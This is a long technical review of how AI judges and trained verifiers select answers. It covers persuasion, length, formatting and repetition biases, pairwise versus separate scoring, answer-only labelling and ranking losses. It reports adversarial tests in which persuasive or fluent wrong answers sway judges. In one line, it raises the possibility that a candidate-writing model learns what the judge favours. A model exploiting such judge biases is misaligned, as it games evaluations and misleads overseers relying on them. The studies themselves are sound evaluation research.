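The confidence in a verdict is the judge's rating multiplied by the probability that the model assigned to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, with an average confidence of 0.5 when wrong and 0.8 when right. The weighted error rate is (20 × 0.5) / (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.8), or 13.5%, although the plain error rate is 20%. The weighted rate can therefore fall because the judge makes fewer errors or only because it is less confident when it is wrong.

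For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest with a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, it climbed again for Mistral 7B, rose mildly for the Llama and Granite models, and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little detail to tell a fact from a confident falsehood, while long ones leave more room for emotive language. That may be right, but both sides' answers grew longer together, so the experiment does not show whether a judge will pick a long false answer over a short true one, which is the usual worry about length.

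It also can't isolate the effect of confident language, because only the false answers were argued in the persuasive style. One question asks which historic Spanish football club plays in black and white and has a name beginning with "Real". The answer is Real Union, and the persuasive side argued for Real Madrid. A small model may well choose Real Madrid whatever the argument's tone, because it has never learned about Real Union. A neutral argument for the false answer would have shown how many errors came from ignorance.

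Some evidence suggests that the judges' errors don't come only from ignorance. Most of the models had a higher weighted error rate on the questions that TruthfulQA does not class as adversarial, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they failed mainly because the questions were hard. But Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B had a higher error rate on the adversarial questions, and a non-adversarial question can still concern an obscure fact.

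Other experiments test length more directly by making one answer longer than the other. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik scored five judges on length preference, with positive numbers meaning that a judge favours longer answers. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. When Soumik cut one answer short, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Making a distractor longer therefore helps it with some judges and hurts it slightly with others.

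### Layout, tone and repetition

*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for features of an answer that make AI judges disagree with people. It identifies candidate features from cases where judges and people disagreed. Then, in cases where they agreed, it rewrites an answer to add one feature and counts how often the judge reverses its verdict.

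The 1,830 disagreements came from five public preference datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

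That last figure seems to contradict Soumik, who found GPT-4o nearly neutral on length. Both can be right, because a reversal rate counts changes in either direction, so a judge that sometimes switches to the longer answer and sometimes to the shorter one can have a high reversal rate and no average preference. The two studies also used different pairs of answers. They agree on layout. Soumik found that style, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, was by far the largest bias tested, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges. Position bias never exceeded 0.04.

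A reversal in the audit is not necessarily a wrong choice, because the audit compares AI judges with what people prefer, and a comprehensive list may contain more useful material than the text it replaces. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as language models. The audit will miss any weakness that people and AI judges share, because it looks for features only where the two disagree. It does offer a correction that requires no retraining, which is to estimate how far each feature moves a judge and subtract that amount. EconoTimes reports that this fixed about 31.8% of the shifts that the features had caused.

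Some tests give the wrong answer the better presentation. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a formatting test in which the wrong answer has equations, headed steps and labels while the correct one is plain text. Its tests of authority and confidence make the wrong answer sound more authoritative or confident and the correct one less so. These tests measure the worst case. In best-of-N, where one model usually writes all the candidates, right and wrong answers probably differ much less in layout and tone.

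Repetition makes a judge less likely to choose an answer. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) studied echo, their term for a model repeating itself instead of stopping after its final answer. They took 500 pairs of answers to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and added repeated text to one answer in each pair. Without the added text, the judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A in 65% of the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. Adding repetition to A lowered this to 29%, and adding it to B raised it to 81%.

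When one answer was right and the other wrong, the effect of repetition largely disappeared. Moving the repetition from B to A lowered A's chances by 7 percentage points (95% interval from a loss of 21 to a gain of 6), compared with 52 points when both answers were right or both were wrong. So o3 seems to have relied on repetition mainly when it couldn't choose by correctness. In best-of-N, a cue that only decides between two right answers, or between two wrong ones, does not change whether the final choice is correct. But a weaker judge that can't tell which answer is right may rely on repetition in many more pairs.

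### Two answers side by side

Seeing two answers together could protect a judge from persuasion, since explanations that help both answers equally do not change which one wins. (This concerns how the selector sees the answers. A ranking loss also compares answers, but only during training, and the finished selector may still score each one alone.)

Hwang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on 100 maths questions, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge. They wrote two solutions to each question, A and B, and added persuasive language only to A. Without it, A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41%, and 23% were ties. With an appeal to consistency, A won 42%, B won 40.5%, and ties fell to 17.5%. Nearly all of A's gain came from ties, so the language seems to have worked mostly where the judge had no clear favourite. Six of the seven techniques raised A's share. However, the six-point gain from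 the appeal to consistency is small for 100 questions, and win rates do not show whether the judge moved away from correct solutions.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the two formats on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Their adversarial set has 319 pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One response describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other broadly surveys applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection, which is impressive but isn't what the user wanted.

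The table compares accuracy on these pairs with accuracy on 358 ordinary pairs of chatbot responses. In both sets, pointwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response received the higher score.

| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 75.70% | 87.99% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 88.55% | 95.81% |
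| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 91.90% | 96.09% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 90.22% | 93.85% |

Every judge was more accurate on ordinary pairs when it saw both responses together than when it scored them separately, but less accurate on adversarial pairs. The drop on adversarial pairs was large for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o it was six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo's pairwise accuracy on adversarial pairs was 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it favoured the response that looked better. When it scored each response alone, it did no better than guessing, but it no longer strongly favoured the wrong response.

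A judge that applied the same standard in both formats would rank the two responses in the same order, except where their scores tied. The reversal suggests that seeing both responses changes what the judge focuses on. Jeong and colleagues propose that differences in style or breadth stand out when two responses are side by side, while a failure to follow the instruction is easier to notice when the judge reads a response alone. They cite psychological studies in which people simplified complex choices by relying on a few features.

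Jeong and colleagues had a pairwise judge, apparently GPT-3.5-turbo, list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before deciding. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they read, the judge's reasons correctly described what was wrong with the response it went on to choose. This suggests that many of the errors came from weighing the evidence badly rather than missing it. It does not prove that the judge recognized how serious the flaw was, since it had to list weaknesses for both responses and might have treated the decisive one as minor.

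Pairwise judging has a much larger advantage on MT-Bench, a second set of ordinary pairs. GPT-4o scored 69.41% when it saw both responses and 52.29% when it scored them separately. Much of that gap probably comes from ties, because the separate scores on MT-Bench were whole numbers, while those in the table were averages weighted by the probability of each score. The table is therefore the fairer comparison, and pairwise judging still helps there.

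The better format therefore depends on how often a selector's pairs include a distractor that looks better than the correct answer. If some pairs resemble the adversarial set and the rest resemble the ordinary pairs in the table, scoring responses separately gives GPT-4o-mini higher overall accuracy once adversarial pairs exceed 29% of the total. For GPT-4o, the threshold is 66%, though it rests on that difference of six pairs. Nobody chooses the candidates in ordinary best-of-N to mislead the judge, so pairwise judging may well be the better default there. That could change if the model that writes the candidates has learned which responses the judge tends to favor.

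These adversarial pairs test instruction following. The worse response in each pair looks appealing, as a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer does. However, a judge can find the response's fault by rereading the instruction, whereas finding a false step in an explanation may require solving the problem.

### Analysing each answer alone first

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PrePair, combines separate evaluation with side-by-side comparison. The judge first reads each response separately and writes an analysis of it. It then sees both responses with their analyses and chooses one. This takes an extra run of the model for each response, but the judge can reuse an analysis whenever the same response appears in another comparison.

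On the adversarial pairs, PrePair raised GPT-4o-mini's pairwise accuracy from 68.03% to 78.06%, the same level as scoring the responses separately. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 36.05% to 54.23%. GPT-4's rose from 77.74% to 80.88%, still below its 82.76% for separate scoring. GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly, which raised its accuracy from 85.89% to 86.21%.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the extra writing instead of the separate reading by having judges write the same kind of analysis of each response with both in view. GPT-4o-mini then reached only 68.65%, so nearly all of its improvement came from analysing each response before seeing the other. GPT-4o scored the same either way, so there is no sign that separate reading helped it.

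Written reasoning on its own did not help. When the pairwise judges explained their choice in the usual way, GPT-4o-mini fell to 63.01% on the adversarial pairs and GPT-4o to 83.07%. In a different test with 300 prompts, Landesberg found that asking a judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%. Together with Hwang and colleagues' result on maths solutions, these findings are fairly consistent evidence against simply asking a judge for more reasoning. However, *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges that assess AI research agents, got its best accuracy mostly from pairwise judges that reasoned in writing. Those judges could check an agent's evidence and actions, so reasoning may have helped them more than it helps a judge comparing two short responses. The studies also used models of different ages, and newer ones may reason better.

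On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, PrePair lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.20% with plain pairwise judging to 64.10%, while GPT-4o's stayed the same. By the same reasoning as before, PrePair improves GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy if adversarial pairs make up more than about 24% of those it judges.

### Choosing among more than two answers

In Landesberg's comparison of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 captured nearly three times as much of the possible gain when it saw both responses, which seems to favour pairwise judging much more strongly. This doesn't conflict with Jeong and colleagues' result, because nobody had written Landesberg's responses to mislead a judge. The small differences that a comparison brings out are usually informative unless one response has a misleading advantage. Accuracy also rose with the gap in quality between the responses, from 66.3% where the gap was small to 94.1%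 where it was large.

The advantage did not carry over reliably to choosing one response out of four. Landesberg had two judges score the four responses separately and also compare all six possible pairs. GPT-4.1-mini, tested on 100 prompts, recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. GPT-5, tested on 40 prompts, recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. For both judges, the comparisons used more than twice as much text. When Landesberg simulated using only four of the six comparisons, GPT-5 recovered 73.2%, still less than with separate scores.

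A larger but less complete analysis favors pairwise judging. For 3,741 prompts, Landesberg combined whatever pairwise verdicts were available and recovered 51.3% of the possible gain, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. Almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons. The smaller test has only 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark, so the two sets of results can't be measuring quite the same thing. The safest reading is that pairwise judging has no dependable advantage with four candidates, even when none of them is written to persuade.

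Pairwise comparisons are more dependable when the aim is to rank whole models. Remeli and Hardt combined thousands of verdicts into rankings and checked them against rankings by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, their weakest judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions. It put 38.2% of the pairs of models in the wrong order when it marked answers right or wrong one at a time, but only 20% when it compared answers. Three of the four weak judges did better with comparisons, and correcting for style changed the rankings very little. But a ranking averages over many questions, so a wrong answer that wins one comparison hardly affects it. They also did not test models that had learned to win comparisons without being right.

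In *Time to REFLECT*, judges were less accurate when picking one verified response from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one alternative. Some of that drop is expected, because each extra alternative is another chance for a mistake.

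## Why labelling by final answer teaches selectors to accept bad explanations

Most of the judges described so far were general-purpose models prompted to assess answers. A verifier learns to assess answers from labelled examples, so how it treats explanations depends on what the labels record. Developers usually label by the final answer alone, because comparing an answer with a key is easier than checking an explanation.

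### The usual recipe

The developer samples solutions and labels them as Cobbe and colleagues did, with a 1 if the final answer matches the key and a 0 if it doesn't. Training then adjusts the verifier's probabilities to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

Here N is the number of solutions, y_i is the label of solution i, and p_i is the verifier's probability that it is correct. Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each solution. When the label is 1, the loss is −log p, which is 0.11 if the verifier outputs 90% and 2.30 if it outputs 10%.

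The explanation can change p, the verifier's predicted probability that the answer is correct, but not the label y, which depends only on the final answer. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) imagines a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and reports the result as 12. Both steps are wrong, but the label is 1 because the answer is right. Under cross-entropy loss, a verifier that notices the mistakes and outputs 10% has about 22 times the loss of one that misses them and outputs 90%.

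Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some of their positive examples would contain flawed reasoning. They trained the verifier with squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference, unsurprisingly, since both losses use the same labels. The verifier also output a probability after every token (a word or part of a word), which they suggested encouraged it to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers.

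Verifiers are still trained on labels based on the final answer. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a verifier trained with cross-entropy on 16 solutions per question. *HSRM* (2026) uses 64 per question and adds an AI judge to correct labels where simple rules misread the final answer. The judge checks only whether that answer is equivalent to the answer key.

### How often a right answer has a bad explanation

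Kawabata and Sugawara measured how often right answers come with valid explanations on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, wrote the solutions. GPT-4 judged whether each explanation was factually correct and logical, using supporting facts that come with the questions. The answer was right in 59% of the solutions, but only 19% of those had a valid explanation.

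Out of every 100 solutions, about 11 had a right answer and a valid explanation, 48 had a right answer and a flawed explanation, and 41 had a wrong answer. Labelling by final answer marks the first two groups as correct, so about four in five of the positive examples contain bad reasoning. For example, one question was whether Supreme Court justices serve longer terms than most senators. One solution answered yes, with the explanation that justices serve nine months and that this is longer than a senator's six years. It would be labelled correct because the right answer is yes.

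The 19% may be slightly too low, because GPT-4 had instructions to reject an explanation when in doubt. Kawabata and Sugawara read 100 of the StrategyQA explanations it had rejected and found no error in three. Correcting for that would raise the figure only to about 21%. The 59% is also close to what a model would score mostly by guessing. If it reasoned its way to the right answer on 11 of 100 questions and guessed on the other 89, it would be right about 56% of the time.

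### What the labels still reward

Labelling by final answer correctly gives a persuasive wrong answer a 0. But the positive examples can include bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, which makes bad reasoning a poor sign that an answer is wrong.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probability the verifier gives each kind of solution equals the share of those solutions labelled 1. Suppose that all 41 wrong answers in the StrategyQA figures also had flawed explanations. Then 48 of the 89 solutions with flawed explanations (54%) would be labelled 1, as would all 11 with valid explanations. A verifier that could recognise sound reasoning but had no information about which answers were correct would do best by giving sound solutions nearly 100% and flawed ones 54%. It would still learn to score sound explanations higher, but it would also learn to rate a solution with an obvious flaw as more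 likely right than wrong.

Training gives the verifier no incentive to check the explanation when it can work out or remember the answer itself, because the answer then predicts the label perfectly. When the verifier can neither find the answer nor follow the reasoning, it can only use whatever else tends to accompany right answers, such as length or tone. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well on a much larger model's solutions, and suggested that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly.

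By this reasoning, answer-only labels should do less harm where flawed reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found evidence of this in grade-school maths, where an answer can be any whole number. The predictions of a reward model trained on answer-only labels agreed with people's judgements of each step 85% of the time, but with the model's own training labels only 77% of the time. When a majority vote chose from 96 solutions to each problem, 11.4% of the chosen solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error. When the reward model helped choose, that fell to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% for a selector trained on people's step labels. The exact rates are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed.

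Uesato and colleagues suspect that the reward model found it easier to check the steps than to compute the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, and yes/no questions, with only two possible answers, are very unlike the maths problems they studied. The number of possible answers also seems to affect how often judges' reasons are sound. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed reasons behind 20 to 30% of judges' correct choices between two responses, but very few flawed solutions behind right answers to competition maths problems.

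### Training on better explanations

To test whether the positive examples matter, Kawabata and Sugawara trained verifiers on three versions of the StrategyQA data. The sets were the same size, and wrong answers served as the negative examples in all of them. Only the positives differed:

- For the low-quality set, they took wrong solutions and replaced the final answer with the right one, so that almost none of the explanations were valid.
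- The ordinary set used right answers whatever their explanations, as in the usual recipe.
- The high-quality set used only right answers with explanations that GPT-4 had accepted.

Each test question had five candidate solutions: one with a right answer and a valid explanation, two with right answers but flawed explanations, and two with wrong answers and flawed explanations. Rationale accuracy is the share of questions on which the verifier picks the candidate with the valid explanation, so random choice scores 20%. Answer accuracy is the share on which it picks any of the three candidates with right answers, so random choice scores 60%.

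The verifier trained on high-quality positives had clearly higher rationale accuracy than the ordinary one, while the verifier trained on low-quality positives scored near 20%. When Kawabata and Sugawara swapped high-quality examples into the ordinary set a tenth at a time, rationale accuracy rose but answer accuracy stayed largely the same. The verifier was therefore picking about as many wrong answers as before, but had become better at telling a well-argued right answer from a badly argued one.

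### Choosing training examples by tournament

Having GPT-4 check every explanation is expensive and requires a stronger model than the one being trained. Kawabata and Sugawara's method, REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection), has the small model choose among its own explanations instead.

For each training question, Llama-2 7B writes many solutions, and REPS discards those with wrong answers. Eight of the rest enter a knockout tournament. In each match, REPS gives the same model the question, the right answer and two explanations. The model writes a justification and then picks the more factual and logical explanation. It does this five times, with the order of the explanations alternating, and the majority decides the match. The seven matches take 35 comparisons in total, and the winning solution becomes the positive example for that question.

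The tournament always produces a winner, even if all eight explanations are bad. If each had an independent 19% chance of being valid, all eight would be bad on 18.5% of questions (0.81⁸). The figure is probably higher, because bad explanations cluster on questions that are hard for the model. The losing solutions are also discarded instead of becoming negatives, so the verifier's training data never includes a right answer labelled 0 because its explanation is bad.

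Kawabata and Sugawara tested REPS on StrategyQA, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and DROP (questions about numbers and facts in a passage). They also tried a pointwise alternative, in which Llama-2 scored each of the eight explanations separately from 1 to 5 and the explanation with the highest average score became the positive example. Task performance in the table is ordinary best-of-N accuracy with five unfiltered solutions per question.

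| Measure | Positive examples | ARC-Challenge | DROP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale accuracy | Any right answer | 38.90% | 36.02% | 30.13% |
| Rationale accuracy | Pointwise choice | 44.99% | 40.66% | 30.39% |
| Rationale accuracy | REPS | 53.05% | 40.90% | 38.96% |
| Task performance | Any right answer | 52.40% | 45.80% | 67.10% |
| Task performance | REPS | 54.75% | 46.90% | 67.25% |

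REPS raised rationale accuracy on all three sets. The verifiers trained on answer-only labels already scored well above 20%. This fits the argument that such labels weaken the training signal for sound reasoning without removing it.

Kawabata and Sugawara say the gain was smaller on DROP because flawed reasoning rarely leads to the right answer there, so the ordinary labels were already fairly clean. That may be part of the reason, but cleaner labels should also have produced a better ordinary verifier, and its rationale accuracy was slightly lower on DROP than on ARC. A model this small may also be poor at checking explanations against a passage.

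The pairwise tournament beat pointwise scoring by about eight points on ARC and StrategyQA, but by only two questions out of 819 on DROP. The tournament is an easier test of pairwise judging than Jeong and colleagues' adversarial pairs, because both explanations in a match support the same right answer and Llama-2 never has to reject a good argument for a wrong one.

When Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of solutions per tournament from 4 to 64 and the number of comparisons per match from 3 to 20, the winning explanations got longer and the verifier's rationale accuracy fell. They attribute this to the model's preference for longer text. Repeated voting cancels random errors but strengthens a consistent bias. If a judge picks the longer of two equally sound explanations 60% of the time, a majority of 5 votes picks it 68% of the time and a majority of 19 votes picks it 81% of the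 time. A larger tournament also applies that preference over more rounds.

### Better explanations but few extra right answers

The gains in task performance are about 28 more right answers out of 1,172 on ARC, 11 out of 1,000 on DROP and one out of 687 on StrategyQA. Only the ARC gain is large enough to matter much. Kawabata and Sugawara do not report answer accuracy for the REPS verifiers on the five-candidate test, so it's unclear how much of the rise in rationale accuracy came from avoiding wrong answers. The small change in task performance suggests that most of the rise came from better choices among candidates with right answers.

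For each set, Kawabata and Sugawara read 100 pairs of solutions where the REPS verifier and the ordinary one had made different choices, and they preferred the REPS choice in 60 to 63% of pairs. That matters to anyone who will read the explanation, such as a student, but it is weak evidence of resistance to persuasion, because the wrong candidates were Llama-2's ordinary mistakes, which nobody had written to be convincing, and because REPS changed only the positive examples.

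One of the published examples shows that a REPS verifier can still choose a bad explanation. On the question of whether photography can be considered abstract art, it chose an explanation that says photography can be non-realistic and abstract art is non-realistic, then concludes that photography cannot be abstract art. The ordinary verifier chose a cruder argument, that photography can be abstract art because both are types of art. Neither argument is valid, but the one the REPS verifier chose looks more carefully reasoned, even though its conclusion contradicts its premises.

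### Newer models and harder problems

Llama-2 7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the 19% is little evidence of how often those models reason badly. Newer studies still find flawed reasoning behind right answers, but the rates depend heavily on who checks and what counts as a flaw.

Advani reports that 50 to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning. On grade-school maths, the average was 55%, about five times the 11.4% that Uesato and colleagues reported for majority voting on the same kind of problems. Different grading probably explains much of that gap. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find major mistakes, while Advani had three AI judges score every step and counted a solution as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. One wrong step was therefore enough for a solution of up to four steps to count as flawed.

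A right answer can also come from memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to a right answer which their reasoning doesn't support. When the models had to answer those questions with no reasoning at all, the right answer was among their top guesses 83% of the time. The large number of possible answers in maths therefore offers less protection than it seemed to, because a memorised answer can be right however many there are. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, finds that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. Some of these solutions also rely on memory, but in others the model corrects itself later, so not all of them are bad explanations.

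Problem difficulty has a more consistent effect. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions that a 72-billion-parameter reward model had picked from up to 256 candidates. However many candidates there were, more of the picked solutions had right answers than had sound reasoning, and the gap was wider on harder problems. The selector doesn't cause all of this gap, since sometimes no candidate has both a right answer and sound reasoning. The checkers also counted missing steps as flaws. But the result suggests that stronger models don't solve the labelling problem if developers train selectors on correspondingly harder questions.

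In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of label by training the same 7-billion-parameter maths model on each, producing two selectors that score individual steps. One set of labels came from people who had checked the steps. In the other, a step counted as good if a model continuing from it could still reach the right final answer. They tested both selectors on 521 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step. The selector trained on people's labels found the faulty step in 174 of them, and the one trained on final-answer labels found it in 19.

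Part of this difference arises because the selector trained on people's labels was stricter. It wrongly flagged 5 to 14% of flawless solutions, depending on the benchmark, while the selector trained on final answers flagged 3 to 6%. That increase is much too small to explain a ninefold difference in faults found, so people's labels did improve the selector's ability to spot bad reasoning. Yet, as with REPS, this improvement produced almost no extra right answers. When each selector picked one of eight solutions, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 64.9% with people's labels and 64.3% with labels from final answers.

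Assessing the steps can produce more right answers when there are many more candidates. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, compares selectors that chose from 500 solutions to each competition maths problem. Those trained on step labels picked significantly more right answers than those trained on final answers, whatever the amount of training data. Labels for whole solutions also worked better when they came from a large model that had assessed the steps than when they came from checking the final answer. The results may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because a choice among 500 depends more on the few wrong solutions that score highest, and a selector that can find a faulty step can reject them.

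## How a ranking loss makes correct explanations outscore wrong ones

Unlike cross-entropy, a ranking loss depends only on the difference between the scores of a correct and a wrong candidate for the same question, which makes it a closer match for best-of-N selection. Whether this makes a selector harder to fool depends on what else differs between the two candidates.

### From two scores to a loss

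The usual ranking loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. If a selector gives the correct candidate a score of s_c and the wrong one s_w, and strength is the exponential of the score, the probability of preferring the correct candidate is

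P = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_c) + exp(s_w)) = σ(s_c − s_w)

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point for the correct candidate gives 73%, and a deficit of one point gives 27%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(s_c − s_w)

The ranking loss is 0.31 when the correct candidate scores one point higher than the wrong one, 0.69 when their scores are equal, and 1.31 when the correct candidate scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

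Training reduces the loss by changing the selector's parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. Writing d for s_c − s_w, the gradient is

∇L = −(1 − σ(d)) (∇s_c − ∇s_w)

The factor 1 − σ(d) measures how wrong the selector is about the pair. It is 0.73 when the correct candidate trails by one point and 0.05 when it leads by three, so the pairs the selector ranks wrongly have the most influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining. The other factor gives the direction of the change, which raises the correct candidate's score relative to the wrong one's.

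In the last layer of a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features that the network has computed for the candidate. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the ranking loss changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two candidates' values for its feature, so the weight doesn't change if those values are the same.

### Many candidates, margins and lists

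A question usually has more than two candidates. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, trained a small verifier on 256 solutions to each maths problem, complete with their explanations. Their loss covers every pair of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. They write it with "energies", which are scores with the sign reversed. In terms of scores, it is

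L = (1 / (P × W)) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Here i runs over the P correct solutions and j over the W wrong ones, and each term equals −log σ(s_i − s_j). Dividing by P × W gives problems equal weight, whether they have one correct and 255 wrong solutions (255 pairs) or 128 of each (16,384 pairs). The loss never compares two correct solutions with each other. A problem whose solutions are all correct or all wrong has no pairs, so it drops out of training.

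Jiang and colleagues label explanations only by their final answers, so a "correct" explanation here is any that came with a right answer. When their verifier chose among 256 solutions by Llama 3 8B, accuracy reached 90.7% on grade-school maths and 63.7% on harder competition problems. Their main comparisons are with other ways of training the maths model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the loss. *HSRM* uses the same loss but takes as input the internal states of the model that wrote the solutions instead of the solutions' text. It matched or beat the verifier from Jiang and colleagues in 15 of 16 settings, which suggests that a selector's input can affect its performance even when the loss stays the same.

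A margin makes the loss more demanding. With a margin m, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(s_c − s_w − m)

With m = 1, a one-point lead for the correct candidate gives the same loss as a tie would without the margin, so training keeps widening the lead.

A list-wise loss compares a correct candidate with all the wrong ones at once, using the softmax function:

L = −log [ exp(s_c) / (exp(s_c) + Σ_j exp(s_j + m)) ]

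With one wrong candidate, the list-wise loss is the same as the pairwise loss with a margin. With several, it pushes each one's score down in proportion to that candidate's softmax probability. Suppose the correct candidate scores 1, two wrong candidates score 2 and 0, and there is no margin. The list-wise loss then pushes the higher-scoring wrong candidate down 7.4 times as hard as the other, compared with 2.7 times for a loss averaged over pairs. It therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong candidate, which is the one that can win in best-of-N.

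Small changes to these formulas can alter how training behaves. *QCRD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to score explanations with a loss that, as printed, has only the wrong explanations in the denominator. With one correct and one wrong explanation, the loss reduces to s_w − s_c. Its gradient with respect to the scores then stays the same size however far ahead the correct explanation is, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even on pairs the selector already ranks correctly.

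Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, used a list-wise loss with a margin to train a selector that scores individual steps. The loss ranks each correct step above the wrong steps in the same solution, and later correct steps above earlier ones. The table shows how often the selector picked a right answer from 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, with separate results for each of the three models that wrote the solutions.

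| Training loss | MetaMath-Mistral 7B | MuggleMath 13B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| List-wise, no margin | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| List-wise, margin 4 | 44.6% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
| List-wise, margin 16 | 39.2% | 35.0% | 39.0% |

Without a margin, the list-wise loss did worse than cross-entropy on two of the three models' solutions. The list-wise selectors in the table trained on about 11% less data, but that probably explains little of a nine-point gap. A moderate margin helped, but a large one removed most of the benefit. Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain from margins, perhaps because they set a different margin for each pair from ratings that may have been noisy, while Li and Li tuned a single value.

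*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on image and text classification. Some pairwise losses did better than cross-entropy and others did worse, even though they directly trained the ordering that the test measured.

### A worked example with two features

A very small selector shows what determines whether a ranking loss protects against persuasive wrong answers. Suppose it scores candidates on only two features, the validity of the explanation and its fluency:

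score = a × validity + b × fluency

Both weights, a and b, start at 1. The correct candidate is valid but clumsy, with features (1, 0), so it scores 1. The wrong candidate is invalid but very fluent, with features (0, 2), so it scores 2. The probability of preferring the correct candidate is σ(1 − 2) = σ(−1), or about 0.27.

We now take one gradient step of size 1 on this pair. The error factor is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, and the correct candidate's features minus the wrong one's are (1, −2). The validity weight rises by 0.73 to 1.73, and the fluency weight falls by 1.46 to −0.46. The correct candidate now scores 1.73 and the wrong one −0.92, so the probability of preferring the correct one is 0.93.

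Ranking's apparent success here depends on the training pair. The table shows the effect of one training step on different pairs, always starting from weights of 1. The last column is the probability that the selector then prefers the clumsy correct candidate to the fluent wrong one.

| Training pair: correct, then wrong | Validity weight | Fluency weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
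| (1, 0) and (0, 2): wrong one more fluent | 1.73 | −0.46 | 0.93 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1): equally fluent | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| (1, 2) and (0, 1): correct one more fluent | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) and (0, 1): both invalid, right answer more fluent | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.18 |

When both candidates are equally fluent, the fluency weight stays at 1, and the selector improves only because the validity weight rises. After six such steps, the clumsy correct candidate outscores the fluent wrong one, but a distractor with a fluency of 3 would still outscore the correct candidate.

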